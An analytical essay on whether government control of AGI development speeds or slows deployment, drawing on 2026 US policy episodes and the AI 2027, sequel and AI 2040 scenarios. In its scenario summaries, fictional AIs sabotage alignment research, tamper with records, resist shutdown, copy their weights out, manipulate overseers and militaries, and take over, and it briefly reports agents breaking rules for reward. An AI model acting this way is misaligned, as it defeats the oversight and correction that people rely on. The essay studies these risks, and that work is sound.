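# Whether state control of AGI development slows or speeds deployment

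## State control, deployment and the two opposing claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Private companies, most of the leading ones American, are trying to build it, and governments have begun to claim a say in what those companies make and when they release it. Writers on AI policy disagree about how a government takeover of development would affect the pace of deployment. Some expect it to slow deployment, since a state can merge rival projects, halt them and take its time. Others expect it to speed deployment, since a state has no customers to lose and may treat the work as a war effort.

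The pace of deployment matters because AGI systems that do AI research might, soon after they arrive, produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. It also matters because an AI may be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers may be unable to withdraw a powerful misaligned system once they deploy it, and detecting misalignment takes time. A delay of a few months could therefore be very valuable. It could also be useless or even harmful if nobody uses the time for testing or if a less careful rival uses it to catch up.

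### The range of state control

State control means government power to decide whether, when and for whom anyone builds or uses an AI, with or without ownership. Its most extreme form is nationalization, the transfer of AI companies or their key assets to government ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise describes seizing a company as the far end of a continuum.

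Most of that continuum is soft nationalization, in which a government controls private AI companies through contracts, orders, licenses and oversight without owning them. The term comes with a forecast that full nationalization will remain a last resort. Governments want particular powers over AI, such as priority in using it for cyber operations or a veto on who else may have it, and they can acquire these powers one at a time as their security worries grow. Taking over companies worth trillions of dollars would cost far more, bring years of litigation and perhaps shrink the country's lead, meaning the time by which one project is ahead of its nearest rival. Critics reply that this reasoning treats AI as a normal industry. They argue that a government that came to believe in superintelligence and fear it would find a way past the legal obstacles, and that the result might be nationalization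 in all but name.

Safety agreements are the lightest form of control. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). Duball describes a four-point plan of independent audits and internal controls, under which the companies still regulate themselves (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

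The Cairo Review expects the United States to move in stages. The first is visibility, in which officials learn what the labs are building. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to require developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. This was a modest use of the law, which can also compel a company to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

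Under conditional permission, officials can hold back a release or restrict who gets a model. They can do this through export controls, which are usually meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. On June 12, 2026, however, the Trump administration used them against a domestic company, forcing Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) draws on this episode for its argument.

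The last stage before a takeover is operational integration: classified development, government priority on chips and electricity, secure facilities for selected models, and defense contracts on which both sides come to depend. A company can decline to sign a contract, but once an agency relies on its model, the agency has reason to resent any limit the company sets. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

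Government ownership can also be partial. The US government held a majority of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009 and has recently taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give public funds five percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times story cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 percent, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes President Trump as sympathetic to the basic idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned other executives that the people who want to nationalize the labs had momentum. The public-stake proposals had not been carried out when Hornstein wrote about them in *An Anthropic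 Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

Much of this debate is about who gets the money, which has little to do with how fast AGI is deployed. A state that holds five percent of a company's shares, with ordinary voting rights, receives dividends but has hardly any influence over the company's decisions. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, gives the state a lot of influence for almost no money. The state can also have the power to license releases without owning any shares.

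A government's formal powers do not show how much control it has in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House opposes regulation but steers the industry by intervening in individual cases, without clear rules. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access to their models whether or not any law requires it. China's government has even less need to own labs, because it can direct computing power, procurement and standards, and can instruct a private lab through party and administrative channels. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering".

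### Four measures of speed

"Faster" can refer to development or to any of three kinds of deployment. Development speed is how quickly a lab produces more capable models. Internal deployment is the use of an AI inside the organization that built it, for example to do further AI research. Military deployment is its use by armed forces or intelligence agencies, and public release makes it available to customers or the general public. A ban on public release could delay public access without slowing development, because the lab could still use its best model to build the next one. That delay offers little reassurance to someone worried about misalignment, because a misaligned system inside a lab may already have access to the lab's computers and code.

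A single order can push these measures in opposite directions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a June 2 executive order, set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

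Suppose a company finishes such a model on March 1 and uses the whole period. Federal agencies get the model immediately. The partners, which may include firms that run critical infrastructure, get it on March 31, and the public gets it then or later. The order gives the state earlier access and may delay access for everyone else, but that part of the order doesn't affect training or the company's own use of the model.

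The size of the effect depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it had already planned a month of private testing, the partners lose no time. Access for testing also differs from use in operations, and the order leaves the terms of use to the framework. Even without an order, a state can use a model that the public can't. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking ability, and by early June 2026, according to reports the Cairo Review cites, the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

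### The two claims as arguments

People who expect state control to slow deployment rely on four premises.

1. One controller ends domestic competition. If a single authority directs every lab in the country, no lab loses customers, investors or staff to a domestic rival by waiting.
2. That controller can afford to wait. It lives on taxes and does not need any particular model to earn its cost back.
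3. It has the authority to stop. A company can halt only its own work, whereas a state can halt everyone's within its borders.
4. It answers for public harm. Officials take the blame when an AI hurts people, so they have to weigh harms that a company could leave to others.

They conclude that a state in charge would deploy AGI later than competing companies would, and would do so on purpose.

People who expect state control to speed deployment start elsewhere.

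1. The state drops the commercial brakes, that is, the reasons a company has to hold a product back, such as liability, reputation, customers' trust or insurers' demands.
2. It sees the rival as a military threat. A company in second place loses sales; a state in second place may fear defeat.
3. It works in secret, so outside scientists, journalists and most legislators cannot object to a danger they have not heard of.
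4. It is hard to sue. People whom a state program harms have fewer ways to make it pay or stop than a company's customers have.

Their conclusion is that a state in charge would deploy AGI sooner than companies would, and with less testing.

The arguments for the two claims mostly concern different rivals and different uses of AGI. Merging the American labs would end the race among them, but the race with China would continue and might intensify, because Beijing would then face an openly declared state project. Whether the merged project could safely wait would depend on its lead. The end of domestic competition might allow a long pause if the project were two years ahead, but almost none if it were two months ahead. The two claims conflict only if they use the same measure of speed, since a state could withhold AGI from the public for years but give it to the air force the week it was ready.

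The economics of the labs give some support to the claim that a state-run lab could wait longer to deploy. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, as the 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points out. A company that holds back a finished model for half a year may lose most of what it could have earned from it. A publicly funded lab would not face that loss, though it could face other pressures, such as an impatient legislature. The essay proposes converting the companies, if they fail in the financial markets, into national labs under democratic control that work for the public benefit.

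The two arguments do conflict over democratic control. Officials answer for harm only if the public can find out about it and connect it with a decision, and secrecy prevents that. In one small example, the White House finalized its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that in mid-October outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. However, a secret review procedure is very different from a secret AGI project, and an unpublished rule can hide needless delay as easily as haste.

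The effect of lawsuits also depends on who is suing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, so American courts are at least open to that sort of challenge. But the June order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and under US law people can sue federal agencies for damages only where Congress has consented.

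A company that wants to sell its product has a stronger legal position. A writer for Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration has in effect created a permit system anyway, since its framework is voluntary in name only. If both are right, the law makes it much harder for a state to hold products back openly than through informal pressure. Neither point much helps a citizen who objects to a military use of AI, because that citizen may never learn enough about it to bring a case.

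### Friction and risk appetite

A third possibility, which belongs to neither camp, is that state control slows deployment through bureaucratic friction. Procedure, staffing and divided authority could cause delay whether or not anyone intends caution. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, makes this complaint about nationalization. It expects review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates to stifle bottom-up discovery, because bureaucracies are good at preserving what exists.

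A record of slow state programs is weak support for the view that states are careful, because friction such as a staff shortage can delay deployment as long as caution does. A cautious agency holds a dangerous model longer than a harmless one and spends the time testing it. An understaffed agency holds both until someone gets to the file, and it may delay a safety fix in the same queue. Friction can also disappear when a president declares an emergency, which is when caution would be most useful.

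Fast programs need the same scrutiny. Risk appetite is how much expected harm a decision-maker accepts for a given gain. A company's directors and a president might both put the chance of disaster from a new system at one percent, while the directors expect some extra revenue from going ahead and the president expects to prevent a military defeat. If the president proceeds and the directors hold off, they may have the same risk appetite but expect different gains.

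A decision should count as evidence of risk appetite only if the decision-maker knew of the risk, had a workable alternative, and chose between them. A government that deploys a system after its own experts have called it safe shows only that it was misinformed. One that had no alternative was constrained, and a delay that nobody decided on is the result of slow process. The test applies to cautious and reckless choices alike. It also limits the use of fiction as evidence. In the scenario AI 2027, an oversight committee votes on whether to slow down, and that vote is evidence of what the scenario's authors find plausible.

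The June order illustrates how the test applies to a real decision. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. The Next Web reported that Trump rejected it on May 21 out of concern that it could weaken America's lead in AI. Twelve days later he signed the voluntary 30-day version. He therefore had a drafted alternative and gave a reason for rejecting it. Whether he knew the risk is harder to establish. The signed text acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations, and its threshold for covered models concerns only hacking ability. The decision is thus some evidence of how much cyber risk the president would accept to stay ahead, but it is hardly evidence about misalignment, which the order does not mention.

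## Government oversight in AI 2027 and AI 2040

The June order does not indicate what a president would do if a lab's own researchers suspected their best model of working against them. Some of the most detailed answers are fictional. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how one American company might build superintelligence and how Washington might respond. They published the scenario in April 2025 as a forecast, after running about 25 tabletop exercises and collecting comments from more than 100 people. The title refers to the year they then thought AGI was most likely to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, write that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance.

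AI 2027 has two endings, which split at a vote in October 2027. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned. It votes to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other.

### How Washington gets a say

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, including the Chinese company DeepCent. It develops its models mainly for AI research. By early 2026, it is finding better training methods 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. That multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September, as OpenBrain moves from Agent-1 to Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

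OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house and releases Agent-1 only when rivals match its older public model. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger when it decides not to release Agent-2, though it mainly wants the model for its own research. In July several trailing American companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper.

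In AI 2027, outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release. Their early results suggest that, with some retraining on public data, it could guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. Competition drives the timing of the release, and OpenBrain doesn't delay it over this finding. The model resists jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into breaking its rules), so terrorists can do little with it while it runs only on the company's servers. In the scenario's fictional polling, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent are unsure.

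The government's involvement in these months mostly concerns security. Officials who see Agent-2 in February are most interested in its hacking ability. A staff memo sets out options up to full nationalization, but the President's advisers, tech industry leaders, talk him out of anything drastic, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, and in May everyone who works on its models needs a clearance. The company takes the opportunity to sideline or fire some employees sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might leak.

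In AI 2027, OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external deployment only. British officials therefore learn nothing about Agent-3 while 200,000 copies of it write code inside the company.

In AI 2027, the trailing companies ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President sides with OpenBrain. In August the White House prepares for the possibility that the American lead will shrink. It could use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' datacenters, and as a last resort it could bomb China's. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. China would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. By this point, before anyone has formed an oversight committee, the government has made the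 project more urgent and more secretive but has not made OpenBrain wait for any safety test.

### The leak and the race ending

Agent-4, the September model, secretly plans to build a successor that will serve its own goals. Researchers come to suspect it because adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but management hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

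In AI 2027, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's power. It softly nationalizes the company by expanding its contract to set up an Oversight Committee, where several officials sit alongside company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

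Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the lead, unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

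In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the model's written rules and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear but the misalignment remains. In November the company deploys Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4 and better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader, afraid of both misalignment and American power, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favor talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

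In AI 2027, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 in December 2027, before ordinary customers get it in mid-2028. Agent-5 convinces the American armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. American commands put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop. Both countries waive red tape in special economic zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

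### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate. The copies then have to message each other in English, and weaker models that can read all the messages help the staff find lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and get contradictory answers, which give OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut the model down.

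The replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, where any serious plotting would show up. It is much less capable than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70.

OpenBrain's lead shrinks as a result, and in November the President uses the Defense Production Act to defend it. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The companies' leaders accept token payments and do not sue because they get a place in the merged project. DeepCent still catches up by December, with AIs of similar ability to OpenBrain's, although OpenBrain has five times as much computing power.

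The caution ends in February 2028, when OpenBrain is slightly ahead again and the President decides against a compromise with China, choosing to race for military superiority instead. When Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April, some alignment researchers beg for more time, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
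| DeepCent's position soon after | Three months behind in November | Level in December |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Public release of a superhuman model | Mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Result | AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 | People survive, and a small committee controls the AIs |

In AI 2027, the vote to slow down delays superintelligence by about four months. It doesn't delay public release, and the robot factories may even grow faster than in the race ending. OpenBrain uses the extra months to replace a model that nobody could check with one whose reasoning people could read, then builds that model's successors.

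### Why the same committee decides differently

When the committee votes in AI 2027, the form of state control, the evidence, the lead over DeepCent and the public anger are the same in both endings, but two of the ten members vote differently. The slowdown ending attributes their decision to public pressure and their own fear of misalignment. However, the leak and the backlash happen before the endings split, so they are also present in the race ending. AI 2027 does not explain why the same pressure changes the vote in only one ending.

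The race ending of AI 2027 was written first, following what seemed most plausible. The other ending was written by returning to the branch point and asking what would most likely leave people in control. AI 2027 does not present the two 6–4 votes as equally likely, and it recommends neither ending. The votes are not evidence of how often a real committee would choose caution.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee first takes a modest, reversible step. This produces better evidence, which justifies a more drastic step. In the race ending, the evidence never improves because the suspect model and its successor help produce it. A government with a seat on the committee but no independent way to test the models is poorly placed to use its authority. The officials and managers who vote also stand to lose power if the project slows down.

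In the race ending of AI 2027, the American lead grows from two months to three, and the President treats the gain as a reason to press on. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives up the lead without knowing whether it can be recovered. A lead makes it possible to slow down, but decision-makers still have to choose to do so. The President uses his power to merge companies only after the committee has slowed down, and he uses it to catch up.

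### The sequel with close competitors

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is far ahead of the rest. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a sequel written with help from the *AI 2027* team, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. It also lets Agent-4 resist its shutdown. It makes several smaller changes, including slightly easier alignment and a US government that "reacts somewhat more competently" to the rapid progress. The sequel thus relaxes the earlier assumption that officials would respond slowly and depend on the company for what they know.

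Competition has mixed effects in this version. Investors and the desire to be first push the companies to sell powerful agents in the spring of 2027. Commercial concerns also restrain both companies, but NeuroMorph acts only after its model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four intensive-care patients die. It immediately takes the model off the market and later raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris had already kept its own model's reasoning readable to protect its reputation for reliability, although this made the model somewhat less efficient.

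The government uses its authority more in *AI 2040* than in *AI 2027*. After the hospital deaths, Congress requires AGI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained AI) for national security tests. It also provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, knowing that the United States could lose the race with China as a result.

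Unlike his counterpart in *AI 2027*, he can replace Agent-4 with Elara-3, which is weaker but seems more trustworthy, so the American program can continue without its best model. The sequel changes both the number of competitors and the competence of the government, so it is hard to say which change produces the shutdown. Its introduction lists government competence among the minor changes, though the order to stop Agent-4 depends directly on it.

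Within weeks, the same President decides there is no more time for deliberation. Agent-4 let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself before the shutdown, and DeepCent has used what it learned from the copy to overtake the Americans. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Meanwhile, Agent-4 spreads its own weights across the internet and persuades more than a dozen governments to run it. Iran attacks an Elaris datacenter in December, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war.

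The United States finally agrees to a treaty that shuts off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first months of 2028. A competent government could have negotiated such a pause earlier, but this one results from a threat. In October, officials had begun to consider a joint pause with China, although the technology to verify one was not ready.

### Plan A and the delay to 2040

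AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* on July 9, 2026, after two stories about races. The new scenario is titled "Plan A" and describes a deal in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

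*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the plan year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the President proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest, rogue AI, and what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

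Neither government trusts the other, so the deal regulates hardware, which is hard to hide. Owners of large datacenters declare their chips, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million. Each country inspects the other's facilities. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. All new training stops during that year, but companies may keep running their existing models.

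In AI 2040, training resumes in 2030 under a multilateral body called the Consortium. It makes nearly all AI research public so that rival labs and outside auditors can see how each company trains its models. It also steers companies toward using larger computers rather than new algorithms to make progress, because a government can switch off a datacenter but can't recall a published algorithm. In 2035, when AIs match top human experts in every field, the Consortium stops further capability gains and gives researchers five years to work on alignment. The careful move to superintelligence starts in 2040.

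The two countries also agree to build their new datacenters where the other side could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed and one side tried to seize the other's datacenters, the owner would destroy its own machines to keep the rival from using them. Each country could therefore expect to lose much of its computing power if it broke the deal. The threat is modeled on nuclear deterrence, but carrying it out would destroy hardware rather than kill people.

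Plan A illustrates how a state can slow the development of the most capable models by years while less capable ones are still deployed very quickly. Private companies still build and sell AI, and because the research is public, dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. The gap in *AI 2027* between the AI a lab uses and the AI the public can buy mostly closes. The American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, according to the authors' own economic model, in which they express limited confidence.

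Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and helped with some of the writing of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) why the delay isn't longer. He points out that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The team calculates that a secret project running on hidden chips would become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

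### The alternatives and their odds

The authors describe several other courses that the United States could take in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each would turn out if the government tried it from early that year, and five of them gave odds on which would happen. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to an AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
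|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown agreed with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | US sabotages China's program and uses the time for safety | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US slows its own labs by regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
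| D | Labs race at close to full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier progress for years or indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Even the most optimistic of the five gives Plan A 15 percent, less than the lowest estimate for an outright race.

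Plan B comes closest to nationalization. The President merges the major labs' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project under his ultimate control and leads a coalition against countries that refuse to join. Washington won't admit foreign inspectors, so those countries can't verify what the Americans are doing. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President has to choose between handing power to the AIs and moving toward war. Lifland expects Plan B to provide more time than Plan C. But the authors also warn that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with a greater concentration of power.

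In Plan C, talks with China fail over inspections, and the leading lab grudgingly pauses. The pause ends when competitors catch up and the companies assure the President that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety and still outpace China. The authors refer readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what follows. They consider Plan C better than a race but still a bad plan, because a few months won't be enough for small, hurried safety teams. By Lifland's estimate, the approach that produces the happier ending of *AI 2027* would fail to prevent an AI takeover more often than it succeeded.

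### Objections to Plan A

The team wrote its policy as a story because it believes that most AI proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Lawfare discussed this test, which the team calls "scenario scrutiny", in a podcast with Kokotajlo. The test can expose a missing step, but passing it shows only that a mechanism is coherent, not that it is likely. A story that needs ten independent events, each with a 90 percent chance, has about a 35 percent chance of happening. The same limit applies to the committee in *AI 2027*. Alexander credits that scenario with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, but an accurate technology forecast is weak evidence that its predictions about presidents and committees will also be accurate.

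Plan A also assumes much of what a skeptic about state control would dispute. Alexander admits that America is wise and farsighted in it "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to act believably. The plan therefore isn't evidence that a government in charge would be careful. Alexander defends it as a minimum standard, arguing that anyone who proposes another policy should be able to describe where it leads and show that the result is at least as good. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted the diplomacy, since the two presidents settle limits on AI by telephone and real agreements usually go through slower procedures. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of the piece too strange to persuade policymakers.

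Several critics think Plan A controls the wrong thing. One argued in the discussion of the announcement that limits on datacenters won't help if researchers discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. A defender pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies toward larger computers. A co-author of the plan added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's dangers and companies' safety arguments. Secrecy also creates a problem between governments, because if both had a very efficient algorithm that the public didn't know about, each could run it without the other noticing.

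One drawback of openness is that it can't be undone. Another commenter thought that when the right policy is uncertain, governments should prefer plans they can later amend, and that total research transparency isn't such a plan. The objection is awkward for the plan because reversibility is one of its principles.

The disagreement about hidden projects is over how much AI research depends on computing power. Alexander puts the hidden share of chips at up to 1.5 percent, slightly more than the scenario's figure. One reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years when the deal stops the world only about a year short of superintelligence. If progress depended on computing power alone, 1.5 percent of the chips would need about 67 years to do one year's work. With the rest of the world publishing its methods, the project could move much faster. A large error in the estimate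 of the project's speed would undermine the plan, since the governments could run out of safe time before finishing the alignment work.

Other critics want a longer halt, closer to Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. It concedes that the agreement would surrender the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be worse.

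The usual objection to a long halt is that it would eventually break down and governments might have little to show for it. Some supporters answer that people could use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that a wiser generation decides what to build. One Plan A author doubted that enhancement would spread through the population within 30 years and worried that a few enhanced researchers might simply race faster. Another proposal in the same discussion was to severely restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which its proposer thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One Plan A author wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

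## The case for and against a single national project

Plan B, in which the President merges the American labs, resembles a forecast that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him as a researcher. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and published a 165-page series of essays, Situational Awareness, alongside it. In the series' chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he considers such a project the only sane option.

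### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects the Project, as he calls it, to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government. It need not involve outright nationalization. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

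He thinks this would make AGI safer because the United States would have a lead and a single project could decide how to use it. He argues that Chinese spies can currently steal a startup's model weights, so a private lab's lead gives little protection. Intelligence agencies could secure a single project, and pooling the West's chips and scientists would put it further ahead. Competing labs might still race through the months when AI rapidly improves AI, since any lab that stopped alone would fall behind. A merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety without first getting rivals to agree.

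Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could do the same job, because he expects the critical year to be more like a war than a safety review. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to the next training run because test results are ambiguous. Then they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, but he doesn't say what they should do.

If the Project went as Aschenbrenner intends, it would speed up AGI development and military deployment, while the public would have to wait for civilian uses. Its leader would have to build AGI quickly, and the armed forces would use superintelligence first, to defend against new weapons and hacking. Companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers before its 707 airliner.

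Aschenbrenner admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to make the hard decisions, but he trusts startups even less than officials. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that the proposal fits oddly with Aschenbrenner's statement that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry. Aschenbrenner says that working at an AI lab changed his mind about this one technology.

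The admission is damaging because a government could be good at guarding weights and buying chips but bad at judging ambiguous evidence about an AI's goals. Its project would then move faster but never pause, or pause at the wrong time.

### His political predictions by late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the US needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. But as early as November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as part of a growing demand for government involvement and, like Aschenbrenner, describes Chinese penetration of the labs as almost certain.

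He also expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push the government into action. This prediction has been fairly accurate. Worries about hacking shaped both Anthropic's handling of Mythos and the White House's June order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

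Aschenbrenner's prediction of a somber, frightened Washington looks weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump, who proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that America is ahead. Aschenbrenner also thought China would probably have launched a formidable AGI effort by the time Washington took AGI seriously, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

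As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner's main prediction has not come true. The leading American labs remain separate companies, and no merged research team is publicly known to exist. His deadline runs to 2028, so he may still be right. So far, officials have intervened in particular releases but left the research in private hands, which is closer to soft nationalization than to the Project.

### What a merger does to the lead

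Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call a rough research note, examines what would change if the government allowed only one project. They point out that the government can be heavily involved without merging projects.

Some argue that ending the race among American labs might help less than it seems, because teams inside a single national project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate labs. Competition also has some good effects on safety, since labs scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

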